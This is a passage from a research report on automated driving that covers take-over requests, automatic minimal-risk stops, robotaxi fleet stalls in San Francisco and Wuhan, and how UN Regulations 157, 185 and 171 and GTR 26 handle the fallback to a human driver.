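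This suggests that skilled drivers do not readily stop paying attention the first time they use such a system. It is weak evidence about ordinary owners. The assessors had to describe their thoughts aloud during the drive, which would itself keep their minds on the road, and they knew that the automation was simulated. Since the dummy wheel did not steer the car, the researchers could not measure how well the assessors would have driven after taking over.

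The review by Liang and colleagues includes 1,143 take-overs that four companies recorded during field tests of automated cars in California. The companies' average take-over times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, faster than in many simulator studies. But these were test drivers whose job, like that of Uber's operator in Tempe, was to watch the road, so their times don't show how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

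The European project L3Pilot tested automated driving on public roads, but according to Wang and Zhou, its open data contain processed indicators rather than recordings of individual take-overs. To judge a slow response, a researcher would need to know what the person was doing, when the alert came and what the traffic looked like. Makers of Level 3 cars could collect this from their customers' cars, with consent, and a large fleet would soon provide enough take-overs to measure the slowest responses. But some makers have paused their Level 3 systems, which reduces the opportunity to collect such data. Data from systems limited to traffic jams would also not show how people cope at 130 km/h, when a car travels 360 metres in ten seconds.

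## Is an automatic stop a safe substitute for a driver?

When nobody answers a take-over request in time, the safety of the people in and around the car depends on where it stops, which of its parts still work and how long it stays there.

### Where the car can stop

The easiest place to stop is the lane the car is in. The car holds its course, turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill. Stopping on the hard shoulder is harder because the car must first find a free stretch and cross any lanes in between. The hardest option, which Kröger and Brettin call limping, is to drive on, usually slowly, to somewhere better such as a motorway exit or a car park.

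| What must still work | Stop in the lane | Stop on the hard shoulder | Stop at a chosen place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Position in the lane and own speed; preferably the road ahead | Also the lanes beside and behind, and whether the shoulder is free | Nearly everything needed for normal driving |
| Steering | Small corrections | One or more lane changes | Bends, slip roads and junctions |
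| Braking | Controlled braking, then a parking brake | Also changes of speed to fit into gaps | Repeated braking over several kilometres |
| Power | About 9 seconds of braking from 130 km/h | Perhaps half a minute | Several minutes |

A car needs more of its systems working to reach a safer stopping place. A car that stops because of roadworks may have no fault and could drive itself to the next exit, whereas one whose rear radar has failed can stop in its lane but cannot tell whether the next lane is free. Braking also makes a lane change harder, because traffic behind closes in faster as the car slows. A car heading for the shoulder should therefore move over early, before it has lost much speed.

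Even an in-lane stop needs steering, since a car that brakes for nine seconds on a bend without steering will leave its lane. The system also needs data on the lane's path. According to The Autopian's engineer, most systems can extrapolate 50 to 120 metres of lane without markings, which is enough to stop from 60 km/h at 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, the car needs 163 metres at that rate, so it would have to brake at 5.4 m/s² or more, or follow a map or the car in front.

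### Spare parts that do not fail together

Karakaya (2024) explains in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* that if the driving system fails completely, only a separate vehicle function can stop the car. The car therefore needs a second controller that can steer and brake, motors for it to use, and a power supply that still works if the main one fails.

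Duplicate parts are much less useful if the same event can disable both. As an invented example, suppose the main power supply fails once in a million hours and the backup fails to start one time in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, the car loses all power once in a billion hours. But if one main failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the backup, such as water in a shared connector, shared causes alone cut all power once in 100 million hours, ten times as often. Kröger and Brettin recommend using different designs for the main and backup parts where possible. They cite the nuclear industry, which found that adding more identical emergency units does not produce extremely low failure rates.

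They also worked through five of their nearly 30 possible triggers in brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. The experts concluded that in most cases the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach a standstill, but that in others it would keep driving in breach of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. This suggests that a car with a stopping function may still fail to stop, although the experts' judgement is no substitute for a measured failure rate.

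### From 60 km/h and from 130 km/h

A car that keeps its speed *v* through a ten-second request covers 10*v*. It then needs *v*²/2*a* metres and *v*/*a* seconds to stop, where *a* is its deceleration. At 4 m/s² this gives:

| | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the request | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance | 35 m | 163 m |
| Braking time | 4 s | 9 s |
| Total | about 200 m in 14 s | about 520 m in 19 s |

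If the car detects a blocked lane 300 metres ahead while travelling at 60 km/h, it can wait the full ten seconds for the user to respond and still stop in time. At 130 km/h, it must start braking after less than four seconds, whether or not the user has responded.

The traffic behind matters just as much. The driver immediately behind is usually not the one in most danger, because if both cars brake equally hard, the gap shrinks only by the distance the second car covers before its driver reacts. At 130 km/h, a driver who keeps a two-second gap and reacts in one and a half seconds stops with 18 metres to spare.

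A driver who arrives later may see the stationary car late, for instance because a van blocked the view. Suppose this driver sees the car three seconds before reaching it, reacts after one and a half seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². A driver travelling at 60 km/h stops about 8 metres short, but one travelling at 130 km/h hits the car at about 75 km/h.

An in-lane stop suits a traffic jam much better than a fast motorway, because the other cars are slow and their drivers expect stationary vehicles. But the jam may clear while the user is still asleep, leaving the car stopped in a lane where others are driving at 130 km/h. A maker that designs a system only for jams still has to plan for this.

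### When the user wakes up halfway

The user may also respond after the car has begun to brake. Karakaya studied this phase in his doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, using a video survey and experiments on driver behaviour. He found that drivers often prefer a different manoeuvre from the car's, and that this is the main reason they intervene. For example, a user who looks up as the car is stopping in the middle lane may steer towards the shoulder without checking the mirror.

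The maker could block such interventions, but that would also stop a user from acting on a hazard the system missed. Karakaya tested a head-up display that supports the driver's decision, and concluded that showing drivers what they can safely do, given the traffic in the neighbouring lanes, can reduce the risk of a collision. An automatic stop at Level 3 is therefore partly a handover, and the maker has to test it with people who wake up or look up during the stop.

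### Two deaths in stationary Teslas

Two crashes in the United States show the danger of stopping in a lane of fast traffic. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a lorry hit a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. The impact pushed the Tesla into a second lorry and killed the Tesla's driver. *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (FOX 35 Orlando, 2025) reported that the highway patrol did not know why the car had stopped. On 31 October, shortly after 3 a.m., a pickup rear-ended another Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona. The Tesla's driver died at the scene.

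Nobody publicly connected these crashes with driver assistance until the end of August 2026. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash by place, time and car model to one of Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Lambert (2026) did the same for the Arizona crash in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*. In both reports, Tesla marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and gave the car's speed as 0 mph.

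*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla blacked out what happened in each crash, which software the car was running and whether the system was meant for that road. Electrek considers two possible explanations for the Florida crash, that the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist or that the driver had a medical emergency. We cannot tell from the public record which is correct, so neither crash is evidence that a minimal-risk manoeuvre went wrong. But a lorry driver coming up from behind has to avoid the stopped car whatever made it stop.

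A driver approaching the stopped car may also be relying on automation. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes two fatal collisions, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using hands-free driver assistance hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds. A manufacturer should not assume that every driver behind its stopped car is watching the road.

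### When a whole fleet stops

In San Francisco, stationary robotaxis did harm by blocking streets. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of the city, and more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark traffic lights or in traffic lanes. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), says that at least three of them directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases.

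Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. Such a backlog grows quickly. If 20 assistants need 30 seconds for each request, they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 a minute come in, 600 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next one to ask will wait another 15 minutes. (Again, these numbers are invented. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for the size of its fleet.)

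Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. Waymo has since changed the software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, and cars don't need to send a request at each dark traffic light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

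The episode also exposed a weakness in the definition of a minimal-risk condition. The definition does not limit how bad a stopping place may be, so a maker can call almost any standstill a minimal-risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith says he has been pushing for four years to add a "floor" to the definition. In his view, a robotaxi arguably belongs in Level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

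A similar failure in China put passengers in more danger. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police called it a system failure and said nobody was hurt, though Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Some of the robotaxis were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with cars passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) writes that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

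凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that the cars made a minimal-risk stop on the spot because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers. By early September, Baidu had resumed service in some suburban districts but had not published a cause, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. If it is correct, each car worked as designed, and the fault lies in a design that stops a car on an elevated road when it loses its connection. A draft Chinese standard would require the car's own system to cope when the connection fails.

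Privately owned cars could stop in large numbers too. Fifty cars with the same software might all reach their limits in a fog bank within a few minutes of each other. Kröger and Brettin warn that a hard shoulder may not have room for several vehicles at once. A test with a single car on an empty track would not reveal this problem.

### Getting out of the lane again

A car stopped in a live lane is more likely to be hit the longer it stays there. If 20 vehicles a minute use the lane and one driver in 5,000 fails to react to the obstacle, the chance of a crash is about 0.4 per cent after one minute and 4 per cent after ten. In reality a queue soon forms, and the danger moves to the drivers who arrive at the end of it.

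Hazard lights help, but are visible only from a limited distance. The driver of an ordinary broken-down car can set out a warning triangle and wait behind the barrier, which a sleeping user cannot do. The car could partly make up for this by sending its position to the emergency services or the road operator, which can close the lane.

A system that stops the car also has to wake the user or find out whether they are ill. An occupant who is awake still needs to know whether to get out, and on an elevated ring road it may be safer to stay inside. In Wuhan, a message on one passenger's screen said to stay in the car with the seat belt on and that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but after ten minutes nobody had come. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and then got out. 凤凰网科技 reports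 that for other passengers, neither the SOS button nor the phone in the back seat brought effective help.

After an automatic stop, someone has to decide what to do with the car. Kröger and Brettin consider privately owned cars with a remote operator, who can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or have it limp to a better place. If the car has stopped in a motorway traffic lane, the operator has to decide at once. If it stopped because of a fault, the operator should check whether it can still reach the shoulder. But the connection may drop during the move, the faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect it to start moving.

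A car on the hard shoulder usually has more time, and it may be right to leave it there even after the original problem has gone. Suppose the rain that stopped it has ended and the operator wants it to rejoin traffic moving at 100 km/h. At 2.5 m/s², it takes 11 seconds to reach that speed, and a vehicle behind gains about 150 metres on it in that time. The car needs a gap of at least 150 metres plus a safe following distance, and sensors that can detect vehicles that far back.

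The operator has to judge all this mainly from data that the stranded car sends, and the car's sensors may be why it stopped. The operator may also be looking after several cars, with long quiet periods followed by sudden heavy demands. Kröger and Brettin expect errors in such conditions, though fewer with experience. They consider remote help indispensable for now but would like the car to do more of its own checking and planning later.

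Many Level 3 cars may have no remote operator. After an automatic stop, the only person who can move such a car is the user, who has just failed to answer a take-over request, so a safe stop includes an automatic call to someone who can send help.

### When the car can do without a request

A stop can replace the take-over request if the car can always reach an acceptably safe place and somebody can move it from there soon enough without the user's help. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge this by how often the car stops, how risky its position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. A take-over request mainly reduces how often the car has to stop.

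If a motorway system reaches its limits 1,000 times, detects this every time, and users fail to answer 5 per cent of its take-over requests, the car makes 50 automatic stops. Without requests, it makes 1,000. If one in-lane stop in a hundred leads to a crash (an invented figure), requests cut the rate of such crashes from one in every 100 times the system reaches its limits to one in every 2,000. An automatic stop may therefore be safe enough as a last resort but far too dangerous as the normal response.

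A system that works only in dense, slow traffic could probably be safe without take-over requests, provided that it handles the jam clearing. A city robotaxi that can pull out of the way without a network connection could probably be safe without them too.

On a fast motorway where the shoulder is missing or often occupied, the car still needs the take-over request, because an alert user can drive on and avoid the stop. The request is especially valuable after a fault that leaves the car without a backup for one of its systems, such as the loss of the backup power supply. The car can still drive normally for a while, so there is time to wake the user and leave the motorway before a second fault makes a controlled stop impossible.

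Kröger and Brettin suggest a stricter rule, under which the system should not drive on roads where a stop would leave the car in an unacceptable position, even if it is able to drive there. For a Level 4 car, that could exclude long bridges and tunnels without a shoulder. The maker of a Level 3 car might argue that the take-over request makes such roads acceptable, but it would then have to show what happens to users who do not respond.

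## What do the United Nations rules require, and what do they leave out?

UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 motorway system to issue a take-over request and, if nobody responds, to stop the car by itself. The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes these regulations under a 1958 treaty. In a country that applies a regulation, an approval authority checks each new type of car before the manufacturer may sell it, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, which entered into force on 22 January 2021.

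A much broader regulation, No. 185, is due to take effect in early 2027. Regulation 171 covers systems that the driver must supervise, and most cars that now steer themselves on European roads use such systems.

### What Regulation 157 adds to the ten-second wait

Besides the staged warnings and the ten-second wait, Regulation 157 sets requirements that do not depend on the user. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane at every speed at which it operates. A Level 3 car approaching the barrier in Anhui at 116 km/h would have had to stop even if the driver did not take over.

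The duty towards pedestrians is weaker. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting someone who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The weaker duty matters less because the system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, but people do walk on motorways after a breakdown.

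The rules are strict about silent failures. The system must recognise "all situations" in which it has to return control to the driver. The manufacturer must declare the types of situation that trigger a request, and the system must check itself continuously. For example, after the car starts, the system has to confirm that it has detected at least one object as far away as its declared sensor range. This check would reveal a dirty or misaligned sensor, but it would have missed the fault in Uber's software, which detected the pedestrian in Tempe and misjudged where she was going.

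No system can recognise every such situation, and these provisions set no maximum rate for the ones it misses. The manufacturer has to convince the inspectors with documents and tests, both on a track and on public roads. In practice, "all" means as many as the inspectors expect, which may differ between authorities.

Regulation 157 is clearer than SAE International's J3016 about a burst tyre. It lists a sudden loss of tyre pressure as an example of a "severe vehicle failure", alongside a loss of power or a brake failure. The system has to manage failures while it is active, so the manufacturer can't leave a blow-out to a user who is watching a film. The manufacturer must declare in advance which severe failures will start the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately. The car may then brake harder than 4 m/s², while still aiming to allow a safe handover. A slow puncture is not a sudden loss of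 pressure, but the system must issue a take-over request as soon as it detects any failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

The user can also trigger a request without meaning to, by pressing the brake or accelerator beyond a certain threshold or by switching on the indicator. A collision that a careful driver would notice also triggers one.

The user can end automated driving by pressing a button that guards against accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that the user has control of the steering. After a take-over request, holding the wheel is enough if the car detects one sign of attention, such as the user looking mainly at the road ahead. This is a weak test because the car checks where the user is looking but cannot check what they have understood.

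After an automatic stop, the user cannot reactivate the system until they have restarted the car. The provisions on the manoeuvre do not require a call for help. A system that complies with them could therefore leave an unconscious user in a live lane until somebody else raises the alarm.

### The lane change required above 60 km/h

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. In June 2022, WP.29 adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The amendment took effect on 4 January 2023. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which requires sensors that cover the sides and rear.

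Under the amendment, a car approved for 130 km/h must be able to change lanes, but it may still stop in the middle lane of a motorway if moving over would be more dangerous.

How much room the car needs behind it follows from the regulation's limits on how hard it may force others to brake. Let *v* be the car's own speed and Δ*v* the extra speed of a vehicle approaching in the next lane. The required distance is

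*d* = Δ*v* × *B* + Δ*v*² / 2*A* + *v* × *C*

where *A* is how hard the other vehicle has to brake, *B* is the time before it begins to brake, and *C* sets the gap that must remain. For an emergency move into a slower lane, the usual values are 3.7 m/s², 0.4 seconds and 0.5 seconds. In an ordinary lane change, *A* is only 3 m/s² and *C* is a full second.

If the sensors detect nobody, the system must still assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range. It must assume a speed of 30 km/h above the limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. On a motorway with a 130 km/h limit, the formula gives these distances if the car holds its speed while changing lanes:

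| Speed of the automated car | Distance the rear sensors must cover |
|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 31 m |
| 100 km/h | 58 m |
| 80 km/h | 87 m |
| 60 km/h | 124 m |

A car with a rear range of 80 metres could thus change lanes at 100 km/h but not at 80 km/h. Yet the regulation normally forbids a lane change in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, presumably so that drivers behind can notice that something is wrong. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² for those three seconds slows from 130 to 87 km/h, and the distance it needs behind it to change lanes grows from 31 to about 76 metres.

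A manufacturer can avoid this problem by braking gently at first. The three-second rule also has exceptions, for example if the hard shoulder is about to end or if the move would be no more critical than an ordinary lane change. Moving onto the shoulder itself is easier, because the system doesn't have to assume that anyone is driving there at more than 80 km/h.

### Drive Pilot, a system that complied

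In December 2021, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first system approved under Regulation 157. Mercedes-Benz began selling it in Germany in May 2022, in the S-Class and the electric EQS. It drove at up to 60 km/h in dense motorway traffic. A later version drove at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane, as long as there was another vehicle to follow.

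Because the car cannot rely on an attentive driver, Mercedes-Benz duplicated the steering, the brakes and the power supply. It also combined cameras and radar with a laser scanner, a detailed map, a sensor in the wheel arch that detects a wet road, and microphones that pick up sirens. A Level 2 car can do without much of this equipment because the driver can hear sirens, see rain and press the brake pedal.

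After an automatic stop, the car placed an emergency call and unlocked its doors to let rescuers in. The call goes beyond Regulation 157's provisions on the manoeuvre and fills one of the regulation's more serious gaps. It adds little cost for a manufacturer whose cars already have an emergency-call system.

Drive Pilot achieved this partly by operating in very limited conditions. Following another vehicle at moderate speed in the right-hand lane makes both driving and stopping easier, since the hard shoulder is next to the car. Drive Pilot's approval is evidence that a manufacturer can meet the requirement in such conditions, but it does not show how easily one could meet it at 130 km/h in the left-hand lane.

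### Regulation 185 and the global regulation

Regulation 157 covers only motorway lane keeping. In June 2026 WP.29 approved two sets of rules for automated driving in general, from traffic-jam systems to robotaxis. The two sets have largely the same technical requirements but fall under different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 treaty, which relies on approval before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty, whose members can use it as a common text for their own laws. Twelve members, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, established GTR 26 by consensus on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

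Neither set of rules had immediate effect. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the parties to the 1958 treaty have six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be considered adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. If the treaty had 57 parties, the number that apply Regulation 157, at least 12 would have to object to block it, which seems unlikely after a vote in favour. GTR 26 has no common starting date. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to explain why if it decides that it cannot.

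| Rules | Vote | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, up to 60 km/h | June 2020 | 22 January 2021 |
| Regulation 157, up to 130 km/h | June 2022 | 4 January 2023 |
| Regulation 185 | June 2026 | About 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object |
| GTR 26 | 24 June 2026 | When each country adopts it |

Under both sets of rules, a system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from systems that do not (ADSF-2). An ADSF-1 system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If no fallback user is available, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. The automatic stop, which J3016 leaves optional at Level 3, is therefore compulsory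 for all ADSF-1 systems on any kind of road.

The rules describe a person who is ready to drive as "suitably engaged". This involves touching the steering wheel and looking at the area that matters for the driving task. Under guidance that the drafters discussed in April 2026, that area may be the windscreen, a side window, a mirror or the instruments, depending on the situation (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

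The new rules seem to have no counterpart to the ten-second wait. The published summaries of the handover provisions mention only the time available for the transition. This would fit the rules' general approach. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

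This approach would let a manufacturer adapt the time budget to the driver, as Liang proposes. But inspectors would have no common minimum to cite when a manufacturer argues that its users need only five seconds.

The evidence behind the manufacturer's figure is therefore crucial. Draft guidance from spring 2026 would ask manufacturers to test with people whose skills and behaviour resemble those of real users, not only with engineers, and encourages them to explain how they chose the number of participants. But in a related passage about testing the fallback, the drafters removed references to user numbers and statistical methods. An inspector who accepted a test with 20 people would learn very little about the slowest users, because detecting rare slow responses takes about 300 people.

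### Gaps that governments already want to close

Within four months of the vote, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, proposed changes to the handover provisions (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Several would bring the new rules closer to the older regulation.

| Part of the handover | Regulation 157 | Proposed for Regulation 185 and GTR 26 |
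|---|---|---|
| User does not react | Stronger warning after 4 seconds at the latest | Stronger warnings if the user is not re-engaging as expected |
| Film or game on the car's own screen | Stops when the request begins | Stops when the handover begins |
| Still no reaction | Automatic stop, normally after at least 10 seconds | Automatic stop once the available time has run out |
| Transfer of steering and braking | System switches off once the user has control; some steering support may fade out gradually | System withdraws gradually and may take over again if the car is not under safe control |

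The sponsors present some of their changes as clarifications, so a proposal to write a duty into the rules does not prove that the duty is missing. But the sponsors probably doubt that every manufacturer and inspector would read the present text in the same way.

Letting the system take over again is the most interesting of these proposals, because Regulation 157 has nothing quite like it. A system that monitored how the driver was coping could help just after the handover, when the risk of a collision often keeps rising. But it would also have to distinguish a driver who is losing control from one who is swerving around something the system has missed, and taking control from the second driver could cause a crash.

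The same sponsors want to make clear that an early notice to get ready does not count as the start of the handover. This would make two-stage warnings easier to use, because a car could tell the user about roadworks a minute ahead without using up the time it must allow for the transition.

The working group expects to present draft amendments by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers could get approvals under the current wording for about two years before then.

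### From a "minimal" to a "mitigated" risk condition

The new rules replace the familiar term "minimal-risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, because stopping a car in a motorway lane hardly minimises the risk. It also sets a lower standard, since almost any stop is less dangerous than letting a car carry on with no capable driver.

The rules specify when a system must reach this condition, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed explanation, under which the vehicle should normally be at a standstill with the parking brake on. Under this proposal, it may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what it can still do.

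Manufacturers have to report cases in which a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records SAE International's view, from April 2026, that this does not include a system that stops in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. On that reading, the Baidu robotaxis that stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road in Wuhan would have reached the required condition, so Baidu would not have had to report the stops as failures. A collision during or after a stop might still be reportable on other grounds.

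SAE also proposed guidance under which every system that leaves its operating conditions must at least aim for a safe location and comply with traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). This is better than having no such requirement, but it is hard to enforce if nobody has defined a safe location. The rules still lack the "floor" that Bryant Walker Smith wants. A regulator could supply one without prescribing a single stopping place, for instance by ruling out stops in a fast traffic lane unless a fault leaves no alternative.

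Britain listed further open questions in September 2026, including how to assess the risk of a stop and what the manufacturer must do afterwards. It also found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment, so an inspector may know what a system must do but not how to check that it does it.

### Falling back to supervised assistance

On 3 December 2025, Germany and Britain proposed a different kind of fallback, from an automated driving system (ADS) to driver assistance (ADAS). GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025) lists it as a "Proposal to permit ADS fallback to ADAS assisted driving". The car would continue to steer and control its speed, but the person would have to watch the road again.

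This could make some handovers easier. Suppose a system is allowed to drive itself only up to 95 km/h, and the traffic speeds up to 110 km/h. The car is working properly and could easily hold its lane at the higher speed with the user supervising. A user who has just looked up from a screen might be safer with that help than if they had to steer, brake and understand the traffic all at once.

The danger is that the car feels the same before and after the change, so someone who glances up, touches the wheel and sees the car still following the lane may return to the film. Many drivers in Pipkorn's first experiment made a similar mistake when they waited for an assisted car to avoid an obstacle.

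Under Regulation 157, when the automated system turns off, the car may not switch automatically to any function that continuously steers it or controls its speed. It may reduce its steering support gradually to help the driver get used to steering again, and emergency braking and stability control must remain on. A driver who wants Level 2 assistance has to turn it on deliberately, which at least makes the change of role hard to miss.

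The new rules appear to leave unfinished the question of transitions from automated driving (ADS) to driver assistance (ADAS). In May 2026 the working group put "ADS to ADAS transitions" on its list for future work, among existing items that need amendment or improvement. Whatever the group decides, supervised assistance cannot replace the automatic stop, because it depends on a person who is awake and watching and so fails in the cases the stop is meant for.

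### Supervised systems under Regulation 171

These handover duties don't apply to a car whose driver has to supervise it. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets minimum safety requirements for what it calls driver control assistance systems. Its text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, equates them with SAE Level 2. The car has to monitor the driver's engagement and respond if the driver stops supervising. But the regulation has no equivalent of the ten seconds during which a Level 3 car keeps driving for someone who has looked away.

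In January 2026 a WP.29 working party endorsed an extension of Regulation 171 that permits previously restricted features, including manoeuvres the system starts by itself. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), ETSC warns that this opens Europe to "Level 2++", a nickname for systems that handle most of a journey but still need constant supervision. The extension required final approval from WP.29 later in the year, according to ETSC's *Briefing*.

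ETSC mainly objects that such cars appear to drive themselves while the driver still has to supervise them perfectly. Koopman's point that drivers become less ready to step in as the software improves supports this concern. A car that decides when to overtake also gives the driver less reason to watch the traffic than one that waits for a command. ETSC has not shown that the newly permitted features cause more crashes, which would be hard to show before many European drivers have used them. But regulators will probably find it harder to withdraw a feature from a million cars than to delay it until the manufacturer has better evidence.

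Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) reached Europe through this part of the rules. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in 2026, partly under Regulation 171 and partly through exemptions for functions that the regulation did not yet allow. Tesla had said that these functions included lane changes that the car starts while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

European Union law allows exemptions of this kind when a new technology does not fit the existing rules. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. A national authority can then grant provisional approval for its own territory while the European Commission decides whether to authorise approval for the whole Union. Other member states may accept the provisional approval in the meantime.

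The exemptions did not make FSD a Level 3 system. Tesla had to satisfy the RDW that drivers would supervise it, but did not have to provide the take-over request and the wait for the driver to respond that Regulation 157 requires. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the car keeps drivers attentive and how early it warns them of limits they cannot see.

### Do strict duties push manufacturers towards Level 2?

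Under Regulation 171, manufacturers can now offer more features with fewer duties than at Level 3. This raises the concern that strict Level 3 rules may be counterproductive, because they could lead manufacturers to sell advanced Level 2 systems instead. More people may then ride in cars that they wrongly believe are driving themselves.

Recent decisions seem to fit this explanation. Mercedes-Benz has withdrawn Drive Pilot. BMW has dropped the Level 3 system it offered in the 7 Series for €6,000. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced a system in February 2025 but shelved it before it went on sale. All three companies had started with traffic-jam systems limited to 60 km/h.

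However, the timing makes it harder to blame Regulation 157 for the manufacturers' withdrawal. Its main change since 2021 was to allow higher speeds, so it became less restrictive before they withdrew. BMW's system never went above 60 km/h, so it did not need the automatic lane change. Meanwhile, Level 2 systems improved as an alternative, and Regulation 171 gave them more freedom. The difference between the two regulations may well have influenced manufacturers, even if the Level 3 duties alone did not drive them away.

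Cost is a strong rival explanation. At about €6,000 a car, a manufacturer would need more than 200,000 buyers to bring in $1.5 billion, the top of McKinsey's estimate for developing a motorway system, and that excludes hardware such as laser scanners and spare steering motors. A traffic-jam system should cost less to develop, but few people buy an S-Class or a 7 Series. Regulation 157's tests and documents add to the cost. But most of the expensive parts are necessary for any car that has to keep control while its user watches a film, so leaving out the second braking system, for example, would save money mainly by making the car less safe.

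Low demand may matter just as much. Suppose a commuter can use a traffic-jam system for 20 minutes a day on 200 days a year. Over four years, a €6,000 option costs about €22 per hour of free time. If rain, darkness, roadworks and faster traffic reduce its use to five minutes a day, the price rises to about €90 an hour. (These usage figures are invented.) Many buyers prefer a cheaper Level 2 system that works on the whole journey, even though they have to watch the road. Stellantis said it did not launch its system because demand was limited.

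Liability gives manufacturers another reason to prefer Level 2, one that would remain even if WP.29 abolished the ten-second wait. A manufacturer is more likely to have to pay for a crash if a Level 3 system was driving, though the details depend on national law. With Level 2, the manufacturer can cite the driver's duty to supervise.

Comparing Europe with the United States could help to separate these explanations, because Regulation 157 does not apply in the United States. If the regulation were the main obstacle, manufacturers should abandon Level 3 in Europe and continue with it in the United States. General Motors' plan for an eyes-off Cadillac in 2028 fits that prediction. But Renault, whose main market is Europe, also plans a Level 3 system for 2028. Mercedes-Benz also sold Drive Pilot in California and Nevada, and now offers its American customers a Level 2 system instead. There are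 too few companies to settle the question, and plans for 2028 are weaker evidence than products already on sale.

Cost and demand explain the retreat better than Regulation 157 does. Loosening the Level 3 duties would save manufacturers some money, but it would not make a traffic-jam system useful on an open road. Regulators worried about the gap between the two sets of rules can also narrow it by requiring advanced Level 2 systems to detect their limits and warn the driver in good time.

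## How have China, Britain and Germany written the duty into law?

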